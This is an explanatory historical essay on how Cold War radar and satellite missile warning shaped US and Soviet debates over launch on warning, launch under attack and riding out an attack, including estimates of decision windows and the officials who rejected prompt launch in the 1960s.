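# How Cold War missile warning made launch on warning possible, and what that implies for automated threat assessment

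## What do launch on warning and riding out an attack mean?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after sensors report an enemy attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The main alternative is ride-out, in which a country absorbs the attack and then retaliates with whatever has survived. Launch on warning became a practical option during the Cold War. Around 1960 the United States could expect almost no warning of a missile attack. By the early 1970s its radars and satellites were expected to provide nearly thirty minutes, and the Soviet Union was building its own warning system. It is still unclear whether those minutes gave leaders time to think or gave their forces a way to fire sooner, and the idea of using AI to assess missile warnings raises the question again.

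### Missiles, silos and recall

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer to its target. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified government records, describes a 1981 Pentagon report with a scenario in which attacks on American command and communications systems came only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. In the mid-1970s, though, Soviet SLBMs threatened bomber bases and headquarters but were not accurate enough to destroy missile silos, so the threat to American ICBMs came from Soviet ICBMs.

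A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile ready to fire and shields it from blast. It cannot move, so its survival depends on how close a warhead falls. Engineers express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half its warheads will land. In *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a study for the US Congress, Medalia (1981) plotted the odds that a 500-kiloton warhead would destroy a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 2,000 pounds per square inch. Destruction is nearly certain when the error is close to zero, but the odds drop steeply once the error passes a certain size. The attraction of launching early is that even an accurate warhead then hits an empty silo.

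Nobody can call a ballistic missile back after launch. A bomber crew can take off on a doubtful alarm, fly towards its target and turn round if the alarm proves false. A missile burns its engines for a few minutes, and its warheads then coast to wherever the crew aimed them. During the "missile gap" scare at the end of the 1950s, when Americans feared that Soviet missiles had overtaken their own, planners on the National Security Council staff thought it questionable that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. President Reagan's 1981 nuclear directive kept this distinction between bombers and missiles. Bombers had to be ready to take off on warning, but the United States would not rely on an irrevocable launch. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis writes that a new president learns at the nuclear briefing that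 the launch order can go out in minutes and that no one can countermand it afterwards if the alarm was false.

### Two kinds of warning

Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has begun. *Joint Pub 1-02* (1998), the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, lists what a tactical warning of a missile attack contains: the country that fired, the type and size of the attack, the country under attack (which analysts infer from the trajectories) and the time. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, for instance by dispersing its nuclear forces. It may arrive days before an attack, but it is a judgement about intentions, which the enemy can still change.

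Official documents do not always distinguish sensor reports, which leave minutes to respond, from intelligence, which leaves hours or days. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", which could come anywhere from minutes to days or longer beforehand. Hayes objects that this definition covers both kinds of warning.

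### The possible responses, in order of timing

Pre-emption comes earliest, when a country strikes because it believes its enemy is about to. Until 2011, the Department of Defense dictionary's definition of pre-emption required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". That evidence can only be strategic warning, since nobody has fired yet. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American nuclear war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included both pre-emptive and retaliatory strikes.

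Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors detect an enemy attack but before any warheads land. In an earlier edition of its documents, from 2001, the National Security Archive placed this policy "just short of preemption", which is fair. The leader is acting on data about an attack, and if the data are wrong, the retaliation is a first strike.

Launch under attack is the official American term, and its formal definition is nearly the same as that of launch on warning. *Joint Pub 1-02* defines it as the execution of SIOP forces by the National Command Authorities (the president and the secretary of defense, or their successors) after tactical warning of a strategic nuclear attack and "prior to first impact". Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, used the phrase more narrowly. Some senior commanders had been given authority in advance to order nuclear strikes.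 According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman ICBM launch officer and critic of prompt launch, their instructions required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction. Strategic Air Command called this delayed response launch under attack. In 1975 RAND analysts considered a version that required better information than warning satellites could supply. They left open whether it should also require confirmed reports of explosions on American soil.

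Riding out an attack means putting off the decision to retaliate until the attack has landed. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly said they preferred this option because it leaves enough time to analyse the situation and catch errors in the data. It requires that enough weapons survive, along with somebody who has the authority to give the order and some means of sending it.

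Soviet planners divided the sequence at a different point. Their *otvetnyy udar*, or retaliatory strike, corresponds to ride-out. Their *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, literally a retaliatory-meeting strike, is launched while the attack is still in progress, but only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory have shown that the attack is real. That is too late to count as launch under attack by the Joint Chiefs' definition. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls this kind of strike launch from under attack, and reserves "true launch on warning" for a launch ordered on early-warning data alone.

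| Response | What prompts the order | What has happened on home territory | Soviet term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Intelligence that an attack is imminent | Nothing; the enemy has not fired | – |
| Launch on warning | Sensor reports of missiles in flight | Nothing yet | *vstrechnyy udar* (meeting strike) |
| Launch under attack | Officially the same; in narrower use, a confirmed attack | Officially nothing yet | Nearest: *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which requires explosions |
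| Ride-out | The attack itself | The warheads have landed | *otvetnyy udar* (retaliatory strike) |

Writers use these labels loosely, so a quotation proves little until one knows what its author meant by them. The National Security Archive quotes the Joint Chiefs' "prior to first impact", but its notes on a 1958 State Department memo also apply "launch under attack" to a case where bombs and missiles are already falling on Britain and the United States. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, uses the phrase for a response made before most of the nuclear forces are gone, which allows for some losses. The ambiguity also affects the history of Soviet policy. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, calls the main Soviet option the "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike"; Podvig now denies that launch on warning was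 the primary option. Launch on warning as the Joint Chiefs defined it is a human decision, but Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, a magazine article, describes a system that would leave the decision "entirely to machines", before adding that the version most often considered would let the president answer yes or no.

### Capability, option, policy and dependence

Even with the terms fixed, the statement that a country "has" launch on warning could mean any of four things.

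Launch on warning can refer to a capability, meaning that a country's sensors, communications and missiles work fast enough to launch the missiles before an attack destroys them. A 1978 Pentagon study apparently found that the United States had this capability, but still concluded that launch under attack was no substitute for modernising the ICBM force. The term can also refer to an option that planners have written into the war plan, with targets assigned. The US nuclear war plan, the SIOP, gained such an option on 1 October 1979, for Minuteman missiles only. Or it can refer to policy, meaning what a government has decided or announced about using the option. President Carter's Presidential Directive 59, of 1980, called for pre-planned options to launch vulnerable ICBMs on warning, while holding that launch on warning was not American policy.

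Dependence is the hardest to establish. A posture depends on launch on warning if its forces could not carry out the war plan after riding out an attack, regardless of official policy. Blair, who served in the Minuteman force from 1972 to 1974, recalled that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing" and that he had practised launch on warning a hundred times.

The events Blair remembers predate the formal option by at least five years, yet in 1981 Medalia still described American policy as building forces that can absorb an attack and then retaliate effectively, which is ride-out. These accounts need not conflict, because they are evidence of different things. A satellite in orbit helps to establish a capability. A drill shows what crews expected to do and is some evidence of dependence, but it cannot show what a president would have ordered. Declarations are weaker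 evidence still. In its published doctrine of 2020, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig points out that such a statement may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and does not make launch on warning the preferred response.

### The absorption claim and its rival

According to the absorption claim, when warning or assessment gets faster, military organisations use the time saved for new options for quick action, leaving none of it for the people who must decide. Stated that loosely, almost any evidence would fit the claim, so it needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

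The quantity to watch is the decision window, the minutes a leader has between hearing of an attack and the last moment at which an order can still get the missiles out:

decision window = total warning − time to assess the warning and reach the leader − time to send the order and launch

If warning rises from fifteen minutes to thirty and the other terms stay the same, the window should widen by fifteen minutes. Under the absorption claim, it will not, or the extra minutes will be no use for deliberation. However, a leader who means to ride out an attack has no launch deadline before the first impact. The deadline appears only when somebody offers the option of launching before impact. New warning can therefore widen the window from nothing to several minutes and still leave the leader under more pressure than before. A fair test has to cover both whether the window widened and whether the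 leader could let it run out without losing the ability to retaliate.

If the claim is right, once a new sensor enters service, planners will write launch options that need the minutes it supplies. Evidence that they used those minutes for something else, such as getting bombers airborne or checking one sensor against another, would weaken the claim. Leaders should also gain no usable time to deliberate, so timelines, exercises or false-alarm records that showed a longer, less hurried decision would count against it. Riding out an attack should also become less prominent in plans, budgets and training. A government that acquired good warning but kept funding forces able to survive an attack, with prompt launch as a secondary option, would be a counterexample. The Soviet Union may be one. Podvig writes that when Moscow began a major programme of early-warning radars in the late 1960s, it was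 not aiming at a launch-on-warning capability.

The general claim that warning time always ends up being used for prompt launch has no obvious author. The closest published version is Blair's argument, as summarised by the National Security Archive, that launch on warning became central to the Soviet and later the Russian posture as Soviet warning systems improved. That argument links better sensors to prompt launch in one country, but leaves open whether Soviet leaders gained or lost time to think. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to Eisenhower, also came close in June 1959, when he told the president that detecting Soviet launches could give the United States time to ready its missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". But he was recommending this use of warning time, not claiming that it always follows.

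On the rival account, vulnerable missiles drove the change and warning only made it possible. As Soviet ICBMs became more accurate and were expected to carry several warheads each, American planners looked for ways to save their own silo-based missiles, and one was to fire them early. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation to the 1970 arms talks, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but conceded that the United States could "be forced" into it if its Minuteman missiles looked vulnerable even in theory. The alternatives he saw were to acquire a first-strike capability or to move the missiles to sea. Medalia likewise lists launch on warning among nine proposals for dealing with ICBM survivability, alongside decoy shelters, antimissile defences and small submarines, and judges it one of only two technically feasible ways to keep the missiles survivable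 in the near term.

On this account, interest in prompt launch should rise with the accuracy and number of enemy warheads, and fall if the missiles become safe again. It should also be weak where weapons are hard to find, since a submarine's missiles do not need to be fired early to save them. That last prediction does not fit well with a change in the 1980s, when American planners added bombers and submarine-launched missiles to the launch-under-attack option because Strategic Air Command argued that ICBMs alone could not meet the war plan's objectives.

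Under both accounts, the sensors come before launch on warning, since nobody can act on a warning they do not have, so that sequence cannot help us choose between them. Better evidence comes from periods when warning improved while missiles were still safe in their silos, or when missiles looked vulnerable and warning was still poor. If prompt launch became established while the silos were safe, that would support the absorption claim; if it did so only once they were in danger, that would support the rival account.

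## How many minutes did each new sensor add, and what used them up?

At the start of 1960, American leaders would probably have learned of a Soviet ICBM only when it landed. Over the next decade the Air Force built sensors that detected missiles earlier in flight or picked up kinds of attack that older sensors missed. The president could not use all the added minutes, because officers had to check each report and pass it on, and an order to launch took time to carry out.

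### What the sensors could see

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) came first. Its radars began work at Thule, Greenland, in September 1960, at Clear, Alaska, in June 1961, and at Fylingdales Moor, England, in January 1964. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line, so BMEWS could detect a missile only once it had climbed above the horizon, at a range of up to about 3,000 miles. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history prepared for the Pentagon, puts the minimum warning at close to fifteen minutes. BMEWS also gave a rough count of the warheads and an approximate time and area of impact.

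McNamara (1961), the secretary of defense, gave a wider range in a secret reply to Senator John Stennis, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on military preparedness. He expected BMEWS to provide fifteen to twenty-five minutes of warning in the kind of attack he thought most probable up to 1963. He acknowledged that even with the English station working, a missile could evade detection by flying a very flat or steep trajectory or by coming from the south. The United States also had no means of detecting missiles launched from submarines.

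An infrared sensor in orbit can detect the intense heat of a missile's engine as soon as it fires, without waiting for the missile to cross the horizon. The Air Force tried to build satellites that could do this under the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS). McNamara described a planned network of eight, which would orbit over the poles at an altitude of 2,000 miles from July 1964. He expected them to report a northern attack only three to five minutes sooner than BMEWS, at least through 1964. They would also provide a second, independent report, and could give more than an hour's notice of missiles fired over the Southern Hemisphere, a longer route.

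*Space-Based Early Warning* (Richelson, 2013) describes the test flights of the MIDAS satellites. The first, in February 1960, never separated from its booster and fell into the Atlantic. The second reached orbit that May, but its communications link soon failed. The seventh was the first to clearly detect missiles, in May 1963, after the services had scheduled Minuteman and Polaris launches to test it. According to an official U.S. Space Force history, it made nine detections on that flight. The success proved that the method worked, but it did not lead directly to a warning system, because McNamara had refused to deploy MIDAS the year before. Two more test satellites succeeded in 1966. At least one of them detected the very faint exhaust of a Soviet submarine missile, and the Pentagon decided to go ahead with an operational network.

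The next operational system, 440-L, used radio. Engineers called it an over-the-horizon radar, although Wainstein and colleagues remark that it was not really a radar. Transmitters in the Pacific sent out continuous high-frequency signals, which bounced between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, until they reached receivers in Europe. A missile climbing through the ionosphere with its engines burning disturbed the signals. The receivers could register this five to seven minutes after launch, whatever the missile's direction of approach. In 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM tests. It was operational from 1968 to 1974.

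If an ICBM flies for thirty minutes, detection after five to seven leaves twenty-three to twenty-five minutes of warning. On paper, then, 440-L had recovered most of the missing time before any warning satellite was in service. But it could estimate only roughly how many missiles had risen and from where, and nuclear explosions could black it out for a day or more. In a 1969 paper published by the National Security Archive, White House staff estimated that 50 per cent of its initial reports were false. They expected the coming satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year.

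That satellite belonged to the Defense Support Program (DSP), the operational successor to MIDAS. It was meant to orbit 22,300 miles above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same third of the globe all the time. The first, launched on 5 November 1970, missed its intended orbit. The second, in 1971, reached a position where it could monitor Soviet and Chinese launches, and after two more successful launches the Air Force had satellites over Eurasia, the Atlantic and the Pacific. Richelson notes that a ground station at Nurrungar, in the Australian outback, received data from the Eurasian satellite, while one in Colorado handled the other two.

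In January 1971, the last of the new sensors, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, was not yet in service. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, expected it to give "absolute certainty as to the size of the attack", along with its origin and targets. The National Security Archive thinks he was too optimistic about how quickly such a radar could supply information that anyone could act on. Because it was a ground radar, it could not detect warheads until they came over its horizon, so it would add detail about an attack but no extra minutes of warning.

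| System | In service | What it detected | Warning expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMEWS | 1960–64 onwards | Missiles above the northern horizon | 15 minutes at least; up to 25 in McNamara's estimate |
| MIDAS | Test flights only, 1960–66 | Heat from rocket engines | 3–5 minutes more than BMEWS, as planned in 1961 |
| 440-L | 1968–74 | Radio disturbance from climbing missiles | About 23–25 minutes of a 30-minute flight |
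| DSP | From 1971 | Heat from rocket engines | 27 to nearly 30 minutes |
| Perimeter Acquisition Radar | Still to come in early 1971 | Size, origin and targets of an attack | No earlier than the satellites |

The usual claim that satellites doubled the warning from fifteen minutes to thirty compares the least BMEWS might give with nearly the most DSP could. Wainstein and colleagues make the same comparison more cautiously, with warning rising from fifteen minutes to "perhaps 27". Compared with the top of McNamara's range for BMEWS, the gain is only a few minutes. Planners had reason to use the BMEWS minimum, since an attacker would choose the trajectory, but that is a bad case, and satellites would not have doubled the warning for every attack.

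According to Wainstein and colleagues, supporters of the DSP satellites in the 1960s valued them mainly for information rather than extra minutes. They wanted to know whether an attack was an accident or the start of a salvo, and whether it was aimed at missile fields or at cities. Presidents had asked for a war plan with choices in it, and could not choose sensibly without knowing what was coming. Officials therefore wanted the satellites partly so that leaders could deliberate, which complicates the absorption claim, at least as an account of motives. However, this evidence reflects how advocates justified an expensive programme, and they had good reason to stress its usefulness to the president.

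### From the sensor to the president

Sensor data went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), whose staff had to work out whether an attack was under way. NORAD informed the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which informed the president and the secretary of defense. BMEWS reports also appeared directly on displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, so the bomber and missile commanders did not have to wait until the president had been told.

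This arrangement worked well for the bombers. In the early 1960s Strategic Air Command kept half its B-52s on fifteen-minute ground alert, and it could get the whole alert force into the air in as little as eleven minutes, with as many as 200 aircraft taking off in the busiest minute. The crews could take off before any decision for war because they could turn back. Wainstein and colleagues write that the purpose of all the missile warning systems was to get the bombers off the ground. They judge that, as late as 1972, the systems served mainly to alert and preserve the retaliatory forces, and gave leaders a poor basis for deciding whether to retaliate. The Air Force thus first used the added warning time to launch bombers quickly, which committed nobody to nuclear war and made it less urgent to fire missiles.

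A president deciding whether to launch missiles needed to know much more. Using a handbook prepared by the Joint Chiefs, the president would choose whether to strike only the weapons that threatened the United States, other military targets as well, or cities and industry too. The president would also choose whether to include China and whether to spare the government and military headquarters around Moscow. Exercises showed that, even with BMEWS and 440-L working, leaders would have to make these choices knowing little more than that some large number of warheads was on its way.

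In July 1970, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of prominent citizens asked by the Nixon administration to review the Pentagon, reported that without confirmed nuclear explosions, perhaps "no President could be sure" that the country was under attack or that it would be right to retaliate. The first DSP satellite was still four months from launch, so the panel's finding is strong evidence about the radars and 440-L but weaker evidence about later systems. Satellites could add a second kind of measurement to the radars', making an error common to both less likely. But they could not confirm nuclear explosions until some warheads had arrived.

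Finding the president and assembling advisers would use up more time. National leaders normally worked from their own offices and conference rooms, and the Pentagon's command center mainly kept them informed and connected. The more survivable alternatives were a bunker in Maryland, a ship, and an aircraft at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. In early plans, the Air Force proposed that the aircraft pick up the president, take off and clear the Washington target area within fifteen minutes. A president who did that on a BMEWS alarm could have used up the entire warning time getting away. Wainstein and colleagues found the idea of moving leaders in time "particularly unreal" in a surprise attack.

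### From the order to a missile in flight

Once the president had decided, the Pentagon's command center would draw up the order and send it to the commanders and launch crews. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, an account of the procedure at a preserved Minuteman site, describes the crew's part as beginning with an alarm in the underground launch control center. The crew then had to decode the message, check that it was genuine and carry it out. A Minuteman squadron had fifty missiles and five such centers, any two of which could launch all fifty missiles.

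The decision window introduced earlier can now be written with each of these steps separate:

decision window = warning at first detection − assessment − transmission of the order − crew action − escape from the silo

"Escape" is the time a missile needs after ignition to get clear of explosions around its base. Somebody must find the president, explain the situation and get a decision in the time left after subtracting all four.

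In 1961 Stennis asked McNamara whether fifteen minutes would be enough to pass on the warning, give the command, communicate it and launch American weapons before enemy weapons landed. McNamara said it would. He said officials could assess the warning, convene an emergency conference with the president and transmit the order, and still have time to launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds.

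McNamara's answer to the senator is credible about bombers, because the alert force could take off within eleven minutes. It is much less credible about missiles. Atlas burned liquid fuel, and first-generation liquid-fuelled missiles could need up to fifteen minutes to react, which would have used up the entire warning before anyone had assessed it. William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive's 2001 edition of the documents, doubted that the plan was workable unless the missiles were already fuelled and on alert. The answer shows what the Pentagon was prepared to tell a senator, but it is poor evidence of what crews could have done.

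Minuteman removed that delay because it burned solid fuel, which stays in the missile ready to light. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary of the Air Force Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that once the first group of twenty missiles was on normal alert, all of them could be launched in thirty seconds. That figure covers only the last step, launching missiles that are ready to go. It excludes the time needed to raise the alarm, assess it, get the president's decision, and send the crew a message that they must decode before they can act.

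*Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a McDonnell Douglas study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, allowed four minutes to format the launch order and transmit it from the Pentagon to the launch control centers, and eleven more for crews to decode and verify it and start the launch. After ignition, a missile would need about another 150 seconds to get far enough away that explosions near the launch area would be unlikely to harm it.

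Together, the four minutes and the eleven minutes use up all fifteen minutes of BMEWS warning. They leave fifteen of the thirty minutes expected from DSP, or twelve and a half after allowing 150 seconds for the missile to escape. Neither calculation includes time for assessment. McDonnell Douglas also assumed that the leaders' decision would take no time, but warned that just assembling the leaders and establishing who was in charge "could consume hours" in a surprise attack.

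Another figure in the study implies an even smaller window. With the warning and command arrangements of 1971, a Minuteman could be ready to launch about nineteen minutes after the attack began. Transmission and crew action account for fifteen of those minutes, so detecting and reporting the attack must have taken roughly four. Soviet ICBMs needed at least thirty minutes to arrive, which leaves eleven minutes, or eight and a half after allowing for escape. Even that assumes NORAD's staff needed no more time to be sure of what they were seeing.

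The largest item, the eleven minutes for the crews, was mostly a matter of choice. The standard had once been six minutes, but the Air Force lengthened it so that no crew would try to launch before all the others had finished preparing. Every crew therefore had to wait for the slowest. McDonnell Douglas described the interval as a safeguard that also kept the attack coordinated, and said it was well above the minimum possible. Engineers had cut the missile's own reaction time to half a minute, but the longer crew procedure added back much of the time saved.

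Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought the study's figure of eleven minutes was wrong for his period of service. He told the National Security Archive in 2019 that launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most, and that eleven might have been the standard in the late 1960s but not afterward. The Archive compares his three minutes with the study's eleven, so his figure is best read as the time for crew action. It does not include the president's decision or, probably, transmission from Washington.

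RAND analysts considered a longer interval in their 1975 report on the future of the ICBM force. They estimated that Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That includes transmission, crew action and at least part of the escape, but again excludes everything before the decision. The estimate fits well with Blair's account. If the crew took three minutes and the flight two and a half, about a minute and a half would remain for transmission. The estimate is inconsistent with a crew that needs eleven minutes.

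| Figures used | Transmission, crew action and escape | Left of BMEWS's 15 minutes | Left of a 30-minute flight seen by satellite | The same, after 4 minutes to detect and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas, 1971 | 4 + 11 + 2.5 = 17.5 | None (2.5 short) | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| The same, with Blair's crew time | 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 | 5.5 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| RAND, 1975 | 7 in all | 8 | 23 | 19 |

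Using the estimate of twenty-seven minutes for DSP instead of thirty would take three minutes off the satellite column. The last column would stay the same because it already allows for a delay in detection. One estimate from the time was longer than any figure in the last column. At a meeting of the government's arms control advisers in January 1971, Commander James Martin said there were "about 20 minutes in there" when the president might decide to launch on warning.

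For the mid-1970s, the shorter crew time is more believable, because Blair had done the job and the RAND figure independently supports him. If it is right, the time available to decide whether to launch ICBMs grew from a few minutes or less under BMEWS to perhaps a quarter of an hour under DSP, partly because of satellites and partly because crews no longer had to wait so long. That counts against the crudest form of the absorption claim, that none of the new time was left for the decision. But this window is measured to the last possible moment for a launch. Assessing the attack and reaching the president would use some of it, and nobody had timed those steps in a real attack.

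The formula counts back from the arrival of a warhead at a missile field, so its deadline does not apply to a president who intends to ride out the attack. That president can order retaliation an hour later, using submarines at sea, bombers that took off on the first alarm and any surviving ICBMs. Extra warning is still useful because it lets more bombers take off and may give the president time to reach safety.

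Ride-out depends on a surviving leader and working communications. In early 1972 a Pentagon study of communications found that the Soviet Union could use less than one per cent of its strategic forces to prevent the launch order from reaching 80 per cent of America's. The study estimated that after spending $4 billion over five to ten years, the United States could expect an attack using 10 per cent of Soviet forces to block the order to 50 per cent of its own. David Packard, who left the Pentagon that year after serving as deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged that the United States might be unable to respond at all to a surprise attack. So a president could be under pressure to decide early even if every silo was safe.

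### When the missiles come from the sea

Submarines made both problems worse, since they could fire from close to the American coast, outside the area BMEWS was built to cover. As an interim measure, the Air Force converted eight long-range air-defence radars along the east and west coasts. They had a range of about 750 nautical miles and gave three to seven minutes' warning. The system was partly working in the late 1960s but was fully operational only in 1971 or 1972. DSP satellites over the Atlantic and Pacific helped by detecting the launches themselves, but the missiles' short flight time still limited the warning.

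Although submarine missiles could not yet destroy the silos, they might have been able to trap Minuteman inside them. In what planners called a pindown attack, submarines would explode warheads high above the Minuteman fields, and the X-rays would disable any missile climbing through. The attack would have to continue until Soviet ICBMs arrived to destroy the silos. McDonnell Douglas calculated that submarine missiles on low, fast trajectories could reach the fields in ten to twelve minutes. A Minuteman could not be ready until about minute nineteen, even with no time allowed for a decision, so the pindown could begin about seven minutes before any Minuteman could launch.

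Even with satellites over the submarine launch areas and a return to the old six-minute standard for crews, launch on warning would have been barely feasible, and only if leaders reacted instantly and the Soviet Union did not develop low-trajectory missiles. The only reliable remedy the analysts found was to keep Soviet submarines at least 500 miles from the coast, by treaty or anti-submarine warfare. Even then, a longer-range missile on a low trajectory would have left leaders less than two minutes to react.

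But pindown would have been difficult. X-rays from a nuclear burst vanish within microseconds, so an attacker would have to keep detonating warheads. Over some of the missile fields, that meant two bursts every fifty seconds. Even under assumptions favourable to the attacker, keeping this up for twenty minutes would have required about 600 Soviet submarine missiles within 100 miles of the American coast. American estimates made in 1970 put the entire Soviet submarine missile force in mid-1971 at 296 to 376 missiles. This shortage protected Minuteman from pindown in 1971 more than any American ability to launch in time did.

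McDonnell Douglas was somewhat reassured by the order in which warheads would arrive. A serious attack would have to hit bomber bases and command centers within the first few minutes, so nuclear explosions on American territory would confirm the sensors' reports before any Minuteman could launch. That would meet the Blue Ribbon Panel's standard of proof. But some of those explosions would hit the command centers through which the president would have to give the order.

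In a mid-1981 report on command and communications, summarised by the National Security Archive, Pentagon analysts rated the prospects for launch under attack as poor, whether the attack came as a surprise or when American forces were on high alert. In the report's 3.5-minute scenario, no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and distribute the order before attacks on the command system began. The analysts considered the chance of assured execution "extremely low".

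The calculation differs slightly in this scenario because the order only has to go out before the command system fails, and the crews can finish their work afterwards. Even so, the four minutes that McDonnell Douglas allowed for transmission exceed the 3.5 minutes available. If transmission took the minute and a half that can be inferred from Blair's and RAND's figures, two minutes would remain to detect the missile, assess the report, reach the president and get an answer. The 3.5 minutes begin when the missile breaks the surface, so a better sensor could not have added to them.

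## Why did Washington reject launch on warning in the 1960s?

The idea of launching on warning came before the sensors it required. In May 1958, more than two years before the first BMEWS radar began operating, State Department official Robert Fearey considered how far the United States could consult Britain before retaliating against a Soviet attack. One of his four cases was an attack that electronic sensors had detected but had not yet landed. The National Security Archive reports that Fearey thought "there might be time" for the two governments to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to send bombers or missiles in reply.

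Over the next eleven years, officials repeatedly considered launch on warning and rejected it. As far as the declassified documents show, no president formally ruled it out. The evidence that officials rejected it consists of staff papers, a decision not to deploy a satellite, one reported outburst and a set of talking points, and the officials involved objected to different things.

### Wiesner's briefing

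On 3 June 1959 James Killian and Jerome Wiesner briefed President Eisenhower on his scientific advisers' conclusions about missile warning. In the memorandum for the briefing, *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age* (Wiesner, 1959), the advisers put little faith in antimissile missiles and preferred to protect American forces by hardening and dispersing bases, making weapons mobile and responding quickly to warning. Radar would supply some of that warning, and airborne heat detectors, if practicable, would supply more by observing Soviet missiles during launch. According to the Archive, the advisers were thinking of detectors on high-flying U-2 aircraft and doubted that the MIDAS satellites could overcome their technical problems.

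Wiesner expected the use of warning to change as American weapons changed. At first, it would let the alert bombers take off. Next, it would give crews time to ready their missiles and fire them before an attack destroyed them, as quoted earlier. Later, when the United States had hardened or mobile missiles that could react quickly, such as Minuteman and Polaris, warning would "only provide some decision time", if leaders needed any. This forecast is the opposite of the absorption claim, because Wiesner saw prompt launch as a stopgap while missiles were vulnerable, after which leaders could use the warning time to decide.

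In the briefing, Wiesner wanted the sensors' warning to wake officials, send up the bombers and start the missile crews preparing. The decision to retaliate would depend on a bomb alarm, a network of detectors that would instantly report the first nuclear explosion. This is closer to what Strategic Air Command meant by launch under attack than to launch on warning, although the Archive treats the briefing as an endorsement of a launch-on-warning capability. Wiesner thought the alarm would leave time to fire because he expected Soviet warheads to arrive over half an hour or more. If they landed together, the first explosion would come too late to save the missiles.

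Three weeks earlier, Vice-Admiral J. H. Sides, who led the Pentagon's weapons evaluation group, had told a meeting of aviation writers that the risk of a false alarm might force the United States to take an attack before retaliating. Sides doubted that the country would ever launch intercontinental missiles "based only on radar warnings", according to *U.S. Confidence In Attacking Strength* (1959), a report in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. No American radar could yet have supplied such warnings when Sides publicly rejected launching on them.

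### Doubts about acting on a sensor report

In July 1960, two months before the first BMEWS station opened, a staff group called the Planning Board objected in the National Security Council's *U. S. Policy on Continental Defense* (1960) to launching "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's information. The Board also thought fifteen minutes was enough time to get the alert bombers into the air, but too little to decide to send bombers or missiles on to their targets before Soviet missiles landed.

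Satellites or other new sensors might add ten minutes of warning, but the Board doubted that even twenty-five minutes would be enough for officers to inform the necessary officials, obtain a decision that the evidence of attack was sufficient, and send out the order. It also doubted that BMEWS or any other system could make the United States confident enough to fire missiles before bombs had exploded.

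The Board concluded that if leaders could not decide before the first impact, somebody with the authority to decide had to survive it. One solution was a doctrine, settled in advance, that let subordinate commanders launch the surviving missiles once the bomb alarm showed that Soviet warheads had hit more than a given number of bases. But the Board did not want to rely on this alone, because nobody could foresee every way a nuclear war might begin, and leaders might want to hold forces back to end the war or deter further attacks. Declining to launch on warning reduced the danger of a war by mistake, but it required either a command system that could survive an attack or officers with the authority to act if that system was destroyed.

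In its earlier edition of the documents, the National Security Archive (2001) described the Board's position as tacit support for launch under attack, since the Board required confirmed explosions before launch. That label fits only loosely, because the Board wrote mainly about launching whatever survived the first strike, which is closer to ride-out. It made one concession to speed, for the early missiles that stood in the open and needed a long countdown. It noted that warning would be of little value for those missiles unless crews could fire them before the attack destroyed them.

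Gerard Smith (1960), who directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, questioned whether missiles needed to react quickly. In June 1960 he read an account of a briefing by General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, about a proposed force of medium-range missiles. Norstad wanted the missiles to be mobile and dispersed so that they could survive an attack, and also ready to react two to five minutes after a warning. Smith argued that missiles that could survive an attack "need not react quickly", and that a main reason for choosing second-generation missiles for Europe had been to avoid the need for an instant reaction.

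Smith was unsure whether Norstad meant to fire before Soviet warheads landed, so he drafted questions for colleagues to ask NATO staff in Paris. He also sat on the Planning Board, and the National Security Archive thinks he probably contributed to the board's July paper. The two documents may therefore reflect the doubts of the same small group of officials.

### McNamara and Schriever

On 6 August 1962, McNamara applied similar reasoning to the budget and ruled against the Air Force's plan to deploy MIDAS satellites. He thought they were too expensive and duplicated other warning systems. He also believed that early warning would matter less as more American missiles went into hardened silos.

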